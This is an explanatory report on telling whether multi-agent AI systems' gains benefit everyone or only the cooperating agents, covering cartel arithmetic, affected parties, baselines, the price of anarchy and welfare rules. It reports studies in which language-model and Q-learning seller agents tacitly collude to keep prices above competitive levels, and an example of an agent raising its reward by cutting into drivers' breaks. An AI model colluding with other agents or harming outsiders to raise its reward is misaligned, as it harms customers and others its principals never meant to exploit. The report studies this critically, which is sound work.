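# Telling whether a multi-agent system's gains are global or only local

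## What local and global improvements are

A multi-agent system is a set of decision-makers, here mostly computer programs, that act in a shared environment. When a group of them learns to do better together, it may have found a way to create more value or to take value from people and programs outside the group. An improvement is local if it makes the group better off and global if it makes everyone the behaviour affects, taken as a whole, better off, but the two can look exactly alike from inside the group.

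Three sellers offer the same good, which costs them nothing to make. Each decides how much to bring to market, and the price settles at 12 minus the total quantity. A seller who cares only about its own profit chooses the quantity that earns it the most, given what the others bring. If the other two bring 6 units between them, a seller who brings q units earns q × (6 − q), which is largest at q = 3. So when all three bring 3, none has a reason to change. Together they sell 9 units at a price of 3 and earn 27. Customers gain too, since most of them would have paid more than 3. Their gain, which economists call the customers' surplus, is the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay, here 9 × 9 / 2, or 40.5. The sellers' profit and the customers' surplus add up to 67.5.

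Now suppose the sellers learn to bring only 2 units each. The price rises to 6, and each seller's profit rises by a third, bringing their combined profits to 36. Customers' surplus drops to 18, so the sum of profits and surplus falls by a fifth, to 54.

Most of the customers' loss is a transfer to the sellers. Customers still buy 6 units and pay 3 more for each, so the sellers receive an extra 18 on those units. The overall loss comes from the 3 units that are no longer sold. Customers lose 4.5 of surplus on those units and the sellers lose 9 of revenue, and nobody receives that 13.5. An engineer who watched only the sellers' profits during training would see steady progress.

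"Competing" in this example means Cournot competition, and *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that its outcome typically lies between perfect competition and monopoly. Perfect competition would push the price to zero and the sum to 72, so under the sellers' ordinary rivalry the sum is already 4.5 below that level.

### Agents, returns and equilibrium

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule, usually learned, that it uses to choose them. Its return is the total reward it collects over an episode, which is one complete run of the task. In the market above, the return is profit. Returns are only a proxy for welfare, because the person an agent acts for may care about things the reward leaves out. In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to raise its return. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such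 agents in one environment, where each has to adapt to others that are adapting to it.

Language-model agents learn, or at least adapt, differently from standard learning algorithms. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compare the two as sellers in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. A standard learner updates its behaviour by a fixed statistical rule from the payoffs it has received. A language-model agent gets its goal from a written prompt, keeps its memory in words, and can form a hypothesis about how a rival will respond. For example, it may pass up a profitable price cut today because it expects the cut to lower the rival's prices tomorrow. An evaluator can still add up such an agent's profits and treat the total as its return, even though no profit formula steers the agent.

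An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Three sellers who bring 3 units each are in equilibrium. The cartel is not an equilibrium if the sellers meet only once. When two of them bring 2 units each, the third does best to bring 4, which raises its earnings from 12 to 16 and cuts the others' to 8 each. Collusion needs repeated meetings, so that cheating today can cost the cheater later. The theory of repeated games then allows a wide range of outcomes, from near-competitive to near-monopoly prices, and Bichler and colleagues stress that it does not predict which one a particular learning process will reach.

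An externality is an effect of one party's action on another that the first party's own reward does not reflect. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems that optimise in a shared environment, where their interactions have effects that no single system's objective includes. For example, no seller's return includes the 22.5 that customers lose to the cartel. Economists usually worry less about effects that work through prices than about effects like pollution, because in a perfectly competitive market a price change only transfers money between buyers and sellers. But when sellers can raise prices by holding back supply, the higher price also prevents trades that would have benefited both sides.

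### The possible patterns

In this report, insiders are the agents that adopt the behaviour under test, together with those they act for. Outsiders are everyone else the behaviour affects, whether or not they act in the system. The affected set is both groups. A local improvement makes the insiders better off, whatever it does to outsiders. A global improvement makes the affected set better off under a stated welfare rule and against a stated baseline. The baseline is the situation with which the evaluator compares the behaviour. This section uses the sum of gains and losses as the welfare rule, but other rules are possible.

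The three-seller market gives several of the patterns when competition is the baseline.

| What the sellers do | Price | Sellers' profits | Customers' surplus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 3 | 27 | 40.5 | 67.5 |
| Collude | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| Overshoot the cartel price | 9 | 27 | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| Fight a price war | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

In collusion, insiders gain and outsiders lose, but the sum across both groups does not always fall. In one market that Bichler and colleagues study, customers buy a fixed amount from the cheapest seller at any price up to a ceiling, so a higher price moves money from customers to sellers without changing the sum. The sum can even rise, as when insiders gain 10 and outsiders lose 4, although the outsiders are worse off.

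Insiders can also gain without any apparent effect on outsiders. Suppose each of the three sellers pays a fixed rent for a storage building, and they learn to share one. Because the rent is fixed, it doesn't affect how much is most profitable to sell, so price and quantity stay the same and the sellers keep the whole saving. Customers are unaffected, but the landlord, who now has two empty buildings, may be worse off. A finding that outsiders are unaffected therefore always depends on which outsiders the evaluator has checked.

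When both groups gain, it is often because the insiders had been interfering with each other. Suppose a road has two owners, one for each half. Every driver needs both halves, and the number of trips is 12 minus the total toll. Acting separately, each owner charges 4. Drivers make 4 trips, the owners collect 32, and the drivers' surplus is 8. If the owners agree on a joint toll of 6, trips rise to 6, revenue to 36 and the drivers' surplus to 18. The cartel ended with exactly the same figures, but there the combined total fell from 67.5 to 54, while here it rises from 40 to 54. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) reports that when customers faced high search costs, simulated learning sellers arrived at prices below those of full competition, and both sides could be better off.

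The price war is the reverse of the opening case. Every seller loses but the system as a whole gains, so a global improvement can occur without a local one. Someone who scored the system by the agents' returns would conclude that learning had failed.

Overshooting is the hardest pattern to detect from returns. At a price of 9 the sellers earn 27, the same as when they competed, while customers lose almost everything. Something close to this happened in an experiment. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put language models in charge of four rival firms, told each to maximise its long-run profit, and gave them no means of communicating. Lee's profit index measures how much of the extra profit available to a monopoly the firms in each market captured. Markets made up of Claude models captured 79 percent, Gemini markets 72 percent, and GPT markets none. The GPT sellers' prices had drifted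 above the monopoly level, where too many customers walk away. Because the profit index alone could make this look like healthy competition, Lee also reports a price index.

Under Lee's demand function from the same experiment, moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises the four firms' joint profit per period from about 0.33 to 0.80, a gain of 0.48 before rounding. Customers lose about 0.66, according to the standard formula for customers' surplus under that kind of demand. Firms and customers together therefore lose here too, though by a smaller proportion than in the three-seller example. Insiders also gain unequally. In markets that mixed the models, those that did most to raise the price earned the least of the extra profit, because their partners priced a few cents below them.

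Learning agents do not always end up in a cartel. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds prices 36 percent above the competitive benchmark with three language-model sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), a language model converged to the equilibrium choice when its rival always made that choice, but prices rose when the rival was another language model. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, arrived at collusive prices, while learners that drop actions with a poor average record settled at competitive prices in the same market. The cartel arithmetic therefore describes a possible outcome, and someone still has to measure whether a given set of agents reaches it.

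### The "local optimum" is a different problem

Whether an improvement is local or global depends on whose score goes up. Machine learning has an older use of "local", in which a search is at a local optimum when no small change to its solution helps, though a better solution exists further away. In that use, one score measures the whole system, and the system is stuck below its best score. The cartel shows the difference, because 36 is the highest joint profit the three sellers can earn, so as a search on their behalf it has succeeded completely.

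The multi-agent counterpart of a local optimum is a poor equilibrium. A single result can raise both the question of whether agents are stuck in one and the question of who gains. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Markets with Congestion* (2026) describes two learning firms with one equilibrium at a price of 0.05 and another at 0.15. They eventually learn the second, which is better for both of them, so they aren't stuck in the worse one. The paper calls the higher price "Pareto-dominant", which ordinarily means that some gain and nobody loses, but the comparison covers only the firms. Customers pay three times as much, and the comparison doesn't show whether less crowding makes up for that.

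The term "social welfare" needs the same caution. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) defines it as the sum of the players' payoffs. This definition is common in game theory and harmless when only the players are affected. But for three identical players with a valuation of 12, the paper's payoff formula gives the three-seller market above, and the "social optimum" is 6 units, the cartel's quantity. Under this definition, agents that move closer to the social optimum could be colluding at their customers' expense.

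### How the question arose in AI research

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a research field to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They distinguish the perspective of an individual trying to cooperate well from that of a planner concerned with a whole population. They also argue that pure conflict is rare. The overwhelming majority of even simple games, with two players and two choices each, contain some common interest, and adding a third player typically gives at least one pair a chance to cooperate, "if only against the third player". Opportunities to cooperate are therefore nearly everywhere, but many come at someone else's expense, so the gains may be only local.

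According to the paper, greater cooperative skill by definition improves the welfare of those who cooperate, but it may harm those they leave out. Criminals cooperate better with anonymous markets and reputation systems, interest groups work together to move wealth to themselves without producing any, and bidders rig auctions. Cooperation can also undermine competition that serves the public, which is why societies forbid firms to fix prices and students to share answers in an exam. The paper treats the risk that early AI deployments might lock in poor equilibria as a separate problem. It leaves open the question of when a particular increase in cooperative ability helps or harms society overall.

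*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) later used the distinction to classify failures. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, and agents with different goals may come into conflict. The remedy for both is better cooperation. The third failure is collusion, in which agents cooperate when they should not. The paper's standard example is the market, where "efficiency results from competition, not cooperation". A test that counts all cooperation as an improvement would therefore count collusion as a success.

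Dafoe and colleagues start from the hypothesis that large increases in cooperative competence, if broadly distributed, tend to benefit people on balance. They give two theoretical arguments and one empirical argument for it.

The first theoretical argument is that cooperation, by definition, directly benefits those who take part and harms the excluded only as a second-order effect, so if the gains in skill are widespread, the direct benefits will plausibly outweigh the harms in aggregate. But a second-order effect can be larger than the direct one. In the three-seller market, the direct effect is a gain of 9 and the indirect effect is a loss of 22.5. Only the sellers became more skilled in that example, and equally skilled customers might form a buyers' group. Still, three sellers can coordinate far more easily than thousands of scattered customers, so equal skill need not bring equal benefit.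 The paper acknowledges that the argument's strength depends on the social context and on the kind of increase in skill.

Their second argument is about coercion. The abilities that help an agent cooperate (understanding others, making credible commitments) also help it threaten and deceive. When both sides get better at coercion, their gains tend to cancel, much as two chess players who both train hard remain about as evenly matched, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. They think this holds best for coercion that only transfers wealth, and for destructive abilities they appeal to deterrence, with nuclear weapons as the example. However, the gains cancel only if both sides improve at a similar rate, and an outsider with no capable agent of its own cannot offset the other side's gains. The argument also does little to address exclusion, since a cartel can charge its customers more without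 threatening them.

The empirical argument is that, historically, larger cooperative structures seem to have been more effective than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones, from single cells to multicellular organisms to colonies, and from tribes to cities to large states. This is the weakest of the three arguments for this report's purpose. "Effective" here means that the larger structures spread and lasted, which they could have done while greatly harming whatever they displaced. Dafoe and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that competition between groups has plausibly driven all of these transitions. If so, the record mostly describes members of the winning groups and leaves out most of what outsiders lost.

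The hypothesis is still a reasonable default about broad trends, but it cannot settle a particular case, and current systems may not meet its condition that competence be broadly distributed. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested language models in a setting where they lost nothing by helping others. It found that some disregarded the collective result even when explicitly told to cooperate, and that more capable models sometimes cooperated less. Lee's sellers, all from their providers' cheapest tier, differed just as widely in how readily they kept prices up.

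## Deciding who is affected and what to compare with

Before measuring anything, an evaluator has to decide whose gains and losses to count and which alternative to compare the behaviour with. Either choice can change whether the same data indicate a global improvement or only a local one.

### Drawing the affected set

Suppose a dozen delivery firms each use an agent to book loading bays in a town centre, and the agents learn to swap slots so that fewer vans wait. The list of those affected starts with the agents that swap. A firm whose agent doesn't swap counts as an outsider, even if it runs the same software.

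The next group to consider is the people the agents act for, here the firms and, through them, the drivers and customers. They don't all gain when the agents' returns rise. For example, an agent rewarded for parcels per hour may increase its reward by cutting into the drivers' breaks. It is also easy to count a gain twice. If an agent's return is its firm's saving, adding that return to the firm's profit counts the same money twice. A saving that the firm passes on to its customers should be counted only as the customers' gain.

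Other parties trade with the insiders or share a resource with them. Firms without agents may find the bays full, and the town collects the booking fees. Residents who hear the vans and cyclists who ride around them have no actions or rewards in the system. They are the easiest to miss because the booking system keeps no record of them. Some people are affected only later, such as a new courier who finds next year that the established firms hold all the good slots.

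The list of affected parties has no natural end, since couriers have suppliers and residents have employers. It can reasonably stop once the largest plausible loss to everyone left out is too small to turn a total gain into a loss. If the firms gain $100 a day and 5,000 residents lose at most one cent each a day, the residents' combined loss of at most $50 cannot reverse the result. A loss of three cents each, or $150 in total, could reverse it, and so could the combined losses of several small groups. This test suits a welfare rule that adds up gains and losses, but under a rule that forbids harm to anyone, even a small loss matters. Under any rule, the list should be final before the results come in, because someone who has seen them can pick the boundary that gives the answer they prefer.

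### Price changes and real damage

Economists call effects like pollution and delays technological externalities, and effects that work through prices pecuniary externalities. The two count differently in a total because one party's loss from a price change is another party's gain.

For example, suppose a region's data centres can supply 100 hours of computing time a day, which sell at $2 an hour. A new group of agents starts buying 20 of those hours, each worth $5 to the agents' users. The price rises to $3, and existing customers give up 20 hours that were worth $2.50 each to them on average.

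| Party | Gain or loss per day |
|---|---|
| The new agents' users | +$40 |
| Existing customers, on the 80 hours they still buy | −$80 |
| Existing customers, on the 20 hours they give up | −$10 |
| Data centres | +$100 |
| Total | +$50 |

The $50 is a real gain, because 20 hours have moved from uses worth $2.50 an hour to uses worth $5 an hour. Leaving the data centres out of the count would give a loss of $50, and leaving out the existing customers would give a gain of $140. Both errors come from counting only one side of a price change. The evaluator has to count both the payer and the recipient of each payment, or ignore payments and add up only what the hours are worth to those who use them.

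Suppose the new agents also resend failed requests so often that everyone's jobs take longer. Customers lose that time and no one else gains it, so the full loss counts toward the total.

A price change can cause real losses by preventing trades, as in a cartel, but also through credit. If many trading agents sell the same asset at once, its price falls, and a firm that has borrowed against that asset may have to repay early and close a sound business. The buyers gain what the sellers lose on the price, but nothing offsets the lost output of the closed business.

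### How long to keep counting

Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish at the start of a season. The fish that the boats leave behind double in weight by the next season, up to the 100 tonnes that the lake can feed. Under the old policy, the boats catch half the fish each season, and the stock always recovers. Then their agents learn to pool sonar readings, and the boats catch 80 percent of the stock each season.

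| Season | Old catch (tonnes) | New catch (tonnes) | Running difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 80 | +30 |
| 2 | 50 | 32 | +12 |
| 3 | 50 | 12.8 | −25.2 |
| 4 | 50 | 5.1 | −70.1 |

The test shows a gain if it runs for two seasons but a loss if it runs for three. The loss may also fall on different crews from those who gained. A crew that retires after the second season comes out ahead, but its successors find 16 tonnes of fish in the lake instead of 100.

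Discounting has a similar effect to a short test. Reinforcement learning commonly multiplies the reward of each later step by a discount factor, so distant rewards count for less. Even if the evaluator counts every future season, the heavier fishing scores higher whenever the factor is below one half per season. An evaluator who uses the discount factor from the agents' training may therefore approve the behaviour that training encouraged. The horizon should be long enough to let whatever the behaviour depletes or builds up, here the stock of fish, settle.

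### Whom benchmarks count

Standard tests of language models are little help with any of this. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at leaderboards that together tracked hundreds of benchmarks in April 2026 and identified only two benchmarks that dealt with multi-agent systems.

Their own benchmark puts six language models into social dilemmas, games in which each player is tempted not to cooperate although all would be better off if everyone did. The models then play the same games with an aid to cooperation, such as repeated play with the same partner, a record of each player's past conduct, a mediator that can choose for the players, or contracts under which players pay one another for particular actions. On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the payoff when nobody cooperates and 1 is the payoff when everybody does. The models averaged 0.07 without aid, 0.23 with the most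 detailed record of past conduct, and 0.80 with contracts.

Tewolde and colleagues count only the players. That covers everyone in the games themselves, but the story behind one of them, the traveler's dilemma, includes someone else who is affected. In this game, each of two players names an amount from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower amount, except that if the amounts differ, $2 moves from the player who asked for more to the one who asked for less. If both name $2, they receive $4 between them, and if both name $5, they receive $10. In the story, the players are travelers claiming compensation from an airline for identical lost luggage, so the airline pays the extra $6. The move from 0 to 1 on the benchmark's scale is then only a transfer from the airline to the travelers, and the total doesn't change when the airline is counted.

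The paper's impact statement warns that cooperation may be undesirable when the cooperating agents disregard others, as in collusion.

A single model's score can mislead even about how the players did as a group. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, where 1 is what it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. In all four of these games, no outcome has a higher total payoff than full cooperation, so one player can score above 1 only if another scores below 1.

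### Choosing the baseline

The zero on that scale, where nobody cooperates, is already a baseline, and there are at least three others in common use.

The old policy is the natural baseline for deciding whether to make a change. The evaluator should run it again under the same conditions as the new one, because its earlier results reflect the conditions at the time. For example, Tewolde and colleagues simulated populations in which better-scoring models gradually replaced worse ones. With repeated play, the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99, while without any aid it fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Repetition therefore raised the score by 0.52 in the original population and by 0.97 in the adapted one. The old policy may also be a poor standard. Sellers who lower a cartel price from 6 to 5 improve on it but still charge more than the competitive price of 3.

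A baseline of no cooperation isolates what cooperation adds, but the evaluator has to specify what would happen instead. The alternative might be no trade, open conflict or ordinary competition. If only the sellers' gains count, a cartel looks much better compared with a ruinous price war than with ordinary competition. Human performance is the relevant baseline when agents would take over work that people now do, though it depends on which people are measured and how well they know the task. Comparing with the best achievable total shows how much room for improvement remains.

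### The price of anarchy

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, proposed a ratio, the price of anarchy, for comparing self-interested behaviour with the best achievable total. It is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total cost. For welfare, where more is better, it is the highest achievable total divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium matches the best achievable total.

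*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which drivers choose between a wide road that always takes one hour and a narrow road that takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so self-interested drivers all take it, and everyone needs an hour. A planner would send half the drivers along each road. Half would then need an hour and the other half 30 minutes, for an average of 0.75 hours, so the price of anarchy is 1 / 0.75, or 4/3.

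A toll on the narrow road can produce the planner's split. If the toll is worth x hours of a driver's time, half the drivers choose each road. Those on the narrow road spend half an hour driving and pay a toll worth another half hour, while the others still spend an hour. No driver is better off. The entire saving, an average of a quarter of an hour per driver, goes to whoever collects the toll, so the toll seems to have achieved nothing if the evaluator leaves out the collector.

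Garrido-Merchán recommends computing the price of anarchy before blaming the training for a poor result. This ratio compares the optimum with the worst equilibrium. If agents fall short of the optimum by exactly this ratio, they may simply have learned what their rewards encourage, and a better training method will not help. A larger shortfall points to a failure to learn, but a smaller one doesn't prove that learning succeeded, because the game may have much better equilibria. The price of stability compares the optimum with the best equilibrium.

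The ratio also depends on the affected set. If only the three sellers in the opening example count, competition has a price of anarchy of 36/27, again 4/3, and forming the cartel reduces it to 1. A training method that aims to lower the ratio could therefore lead sellers to form the cartel. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) describes such a method, in which agents learn to take on part of one another's rewards. It improved results for each agent and for the group in several social dilemmas, including a traffic network.

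### The share of achievable surplus

The price of anarchy describes equilibria, which agents may not reach. The share of achievable surplus measures what they did achieve. It is their total gain over the starting point, divided by the largest total gain possible. For example, traders who start with goods worth 30 and reach 38 out of a possible 40 have 95 percent of the best total but only 80 percent of the achievable gain.

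Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, used this share to compare people with two kinds of program. Groups of three players each started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value between 10 cents and a dollar for every other colour, so two players could both gain by exchanging chips. The players took turns proposing trades, nine in all. After 216 people had played, the researchers repeated the games with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models from 2024, and with Bayesian agents written for this game. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to the values the other players might have and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. When another player accepts or refuses a trade, the agent rules out the values that don't fit that response.

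The optimum was the division of chips with the highest total value that left no player worse off than at the start. The average shares of the achievable surplus, in percent, were:

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74 | 80 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 62 | 54 |
| People | 60 | 59 | 54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42 | 42 | 37 |

The paper's text gives the Bayesian agents' range as 74 to 80 percent, but its table includes a figure of 73. The Bayesian agents' lead over people is statistically significant with three and four colours but not with two. The difference between GPT-4o and people is not significant in any of the three games.

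GPT-4o achieved 62 percent of the possible surplus in the three-colour game, and whether that counts as a gain depends on the baseline. It is a large gain over no trade, but not detectably different from what people achieved. If a platform replaced Bayesian agents with GPT-4o, its traders would lose more than a fifth of their surplus. GPT-4o also fell 38 percent short of the optimum.

The last comparison is too harsh, because the optimum assumes that someone knows every player's private values. Qian and colleagues point out that no decentralised bargaining procedure can guarantee an efficient outcome when values are private and players act in their own interest. Still, the Bayesian agents reached 80 percent without knowing one another's values, so at least 18 of the 38 missing percentage points were attainable.

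The comparison with people has a different weakness, which is that every group consisted of one kind of player. GPT-4o agents tended to make generous offers, and since the other players were also GPT-4o, whatever one of them gave away stayed in the group's total. In a mixed group, some of it might go to the Bayesian agents, which usually ask for more chips than they give. So the fact that GPT-4o matched people's total in this test doesn't show that it would bargain as well as a person on someone's behalf.

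### Why the optimum is rarely known

In the chip game, a computer can easily find the optimum because it only has to divide a few piles of chips among three players whose values it knows. Most systems are much harder to optimize. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint choices in a single step. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (2015) notes that finding the best joint choice is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method stays fast on every such problem as it grows.

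Planning is harder still when agents act over time and each sees only part of the situation. For two or more such agents, *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Calculating the price of anarchy requires finding the worst equilibrium as well as the optimum, and searching for equilibria is also hard. According to *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, it is NP-hard to tell whether any equilibrium reaches a given total payoff, even in symmetric two-player games.

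These results concern the worst case, and some systems have a structure that makes them tractable. If the delay on every road rises linearly with traffic, the price of anarchy for a large population of drivers is at most 4/3 on any road network. Garrido-Merchán explains that the same limit applies to the long-run average of "no-regret" learners, which eventually do about as well as if they had always used their best single action.

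Where the optimum isn't known, the evaluator needs a substitute and should know whether it is likely to be too high or too low. A total that assumes full information is usually too high, which makes the agents look worse than they are. The best total found by training all the agents on their joint reward may be too low, because that training can get stuck, and this makes the agents look better than they are. Dividing the agents' actual total by each substitute gives a range that contains the true share of the optimum they achieve.

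Gemp and colleagues estimate a local price of anarchy from the agents' current policies and their next learning step. The estimate takes little enough computation to use during training, but it compares the agents' current outcome only with nearby ones. Once the agents have stopped learning at a poor equilibrium, the estimate falls to 1, the same value as at the optimum.

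## Choosing a rule for when the whole is better off

So far, "better off as a whole" has meant that the gains add up to more than the losses. This is the usual choice in multi-agent learning. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), for example, measures the collective good by the unweighted sum of the players' rewards and notes that this is common. But the sum is one of several welfare rules, which are formulas for judging how well off a group is from what each party gets. The sum ignores who gains and who loses, and it counts a unit of reward the same for every party. Choosing any particular formula takes a value judgement, as *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) notes.

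### Six rules and one example

Suppose four parties, two insiders and two outsiders, each get 10 under an old policy. The insiders' agents could learn to work together in either of two ways. Option A gives the insiders 20 each and leaves the outsiders with 6 each. Option B gives one insider 30 and the other 15, and leaves the outsiders with 4 each. In the table, n is the number of parties, Rᵢ is what party i gets under the old policy, and R′ᵢ is what it would get after the change.

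| Rule | Condition or formula | Old policy | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto criterion | R′ᵢ ≥ Rᵢ for everyone and R′ᵢ > Rᵢ for someone | – | Fails | Fails |
| Kaldor-Hicks test | Winners could compensate losers and still gain | – | Passes | Passes |
| Sum | R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ | 40 | 52 | 53 |
| Minimum | The smallest Rᵢ | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Nash product | R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ | 10,000 | 14,400 | 7,200 |
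| Equality | 1 − G | 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. It adds up the differences between all the parties, counting each pair twice, and divides by 2n times the total:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Both options raise the sum and lower the minimum, but only A raises the Nash product. The Nash product differs from the sum because it depends on proportional changes. Option A doubles the outcomes of two parties and cuts those of the other two by 40 percent, which multiplies the product by 2 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 1.44. Option B triples one insider's outcome, raises the other's by half, and cuts each outsider's by 60 percent, which multiplies the product by 3 × 1.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.72.

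The Pareto criterion is the least controversial of the six, because each party only has to compare its own outcomes. But almost every change fails it, because someone among thousands of outsiders usually loses a little.

Equality alone can't serve as a welfare rule, because four parties with 1 each score as well as four parties with 10 each. It must be combined with a measure of the total, for example by multiplying the sum by the equality score. This gives 40 for the old policy, 38 for A and 30.75 for B, so A and B both score lower than the old policy and fail.

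*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses a formula that puts the average, the Nash product and the minimum on one scale. For positive outcomes, it raises each one to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root:

(Σᵢ Rᵢᵖ / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes as the sum does when the number of parties is fixed. At p = 0 it is the n-th root of the Nash product, and at minus infinity it is the minimum. The lower p is, the more the result depends on the parties with the least. Option B passes if p is above about 0.22, and option A passes if p is above about −0.51. An evaluator who reports these thresholds tells readers how much concern for the worst-off it takes to reject each option.

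### Compensation that nobody has to pay

The Kaldor-Hicks test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, relaxes the Pareto criterion by requiring only that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Under option A the insiders gain 20 between them and the outsiders lose 8, so the insiders could pay the outsiders 8 and keep 12. When parties can transfer gains one for one, the test gives the same answer as the sum. The common objection is that the test doesn't require the insiders to make the payment. If they keep the 20, it's unclear why the outsiders should care that compensation was possible.

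Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941 that the test can also approve both a change and its reversal, which is a logical flaw. Suppose one firm has two processors and another has one disk. A proposed change would leave the first firm with one processor and the second with two disks. Each firm would rather have one processor and one disk than two of either.

After the change, the second firm could give the first a disk. The first firm would then have a processor and a disk, which it prefers to its original two processors, and the second would have one disk, as it did originally, so the change passes. The reverse change also passes. Once the original equipment is restored, the first firm could give the second a processor. The second firm would then have one of each, which it prefers to two disks, and the first would have one processor, as it did before the reversal.

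A change and its reversal can both pass the compensation test when compensation is made in goods whose value depends on what else the recipient has. This can't happen when everyone's gains and losses are fixed amounts of a single currency, since one total can't be both higher and lower than another. One fix is to approve a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails, but a series of approved changes can still lead back to the start.

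According to *Scitovsky reversals and practical benefit-cost analysis*, lawyers and philosophers have used such reversals to question benefit-cost analysis as a whole. Schmitz and Zerbe (2008) reply in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis* that reversals can occur only in very limited circumstances. They raise the more practical difficulty that paying compensation can itself be expensive. If finding and paying the losers in option A cost more than 12, the winners could not really compensate them.

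### Comparing one party's gains with another's

Adding up rewards assumes that they share a unit, as they do when every reward is a profit in dollars. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, list several reasons why rewards may not share a unit. A cost may be hard to estimate, like the harvest a farm loses when it gets less water, or subjective, like the value of an hour's travel, or self-reported, which gives people a reason to exaggerate. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) gives the example of households that export power to the grid. A household is better off exporting two extra kilowatts than one, but a kilowatt needn't be worth the same to two households.

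Shilov and colleagues argue that the rule should follow from what the evaluator can compare. They draw on older theorems, which assume that an outcome ranks above another if everyone prefers it, and that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on how the parties fare in those two.

| What the evaluator can compare across parties | Rule that fits |
|---|---|
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | Minimum |
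| The sizes of gains and losses, but not who is worse off | Sum, possibly weighted |
| Both | Average, with an optional adjustment for inequality |
| Neither | Nash product of gains over a fixed reference outcome |

If utilities can't be compared between agents at all, no continuous rule meets both conditions. The Nash product becomes available if the ranking may also depend on one fixed reference outcome, at which each agent's utility is set to zero.

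In water allocation, a planner can use the Nash product without knowing how much each farmer values water. Suppose each farmer's benefit is the amount of water received times an unknown value per litre. Maximizing the sum of benefits would give all the water to the farmer with the highest value per litre, so the planner would need to know which farmer that is. In the Nash product, each farmer's value per litre multiplies the result by the same factor however the water is divided, so it doesn't affect which division is best. If the planner weights each farmer by water rights, which enter the product as exponents, the best division is in proportion to those rights. Shilov and colleagues point out that many places already divide water this way.

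The same property keeps the Nash product's ranking unchanged when an engineer rescales a party's reward. Suppose the engineer multiplies the fourth party's reward by 10 to make training more stable. This doesn't change which actions are best for that party's agent. But the sum is now 130 under the old policy, 106 under A and 89 under B, so both options go from passing to failing. All three Nash products rise tenfold and keep their order. The minimum, like the sum, is sensitive to scaling. If the engineer instead divides the first insider's reward by 10, that insider becomes the worst-off party under the old policy, with a score of 1. The minimum is then 2 under A and 3 under B, so B looks best.

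Rescaling a party's reward changes that party's weight in the sum, so it can favor one party by accident. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) uses rescaling deliberately, including any priority among the people an agent serves in their rewards.

*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) shows that the price of anarchy has the same weakness. Its figures fit a game in which two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns 1 and the other earns 4. In equilibrium neither cooperates, so the price of anarchy is 6/4. Tripling the first player's payoffs doesn't change the equilibrium, but it changes the ratio to 13/8. The highest total now comes from the first player exploiting the second (12 + 1) rather than from mutual cooperation (9 + 3). If the payoffs are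 multiplied instead of added, which gives the Nash product, the ratio is 9/4 both before and after the tripling, and mutual cooperation stays best.

This protection does not extend to changes in the zero point from which gains are measured. Suppose each of the four parties would get 4 if the whole system shut down, and the evaluator measures gains from there. The old policy then gives 6 × 6 × 6 × 6, or 1,296, and option A gives 16 × 16 × 2 × 2, or 1,024, so A now fails. The old policy is also a poor zero point when some parties lose. Measured from 10, option A gives 10 × 10 × (−4) × (−4), or 1,600, because the minus signs on the two losses cancel. The formula therefore needs a reference outcome that is no better for anyone than the outcomes being compared. If the evaluator uses the status quo, as Shilov and colleagues do in a traffic example, the rule can only rank changes that harm nobody.

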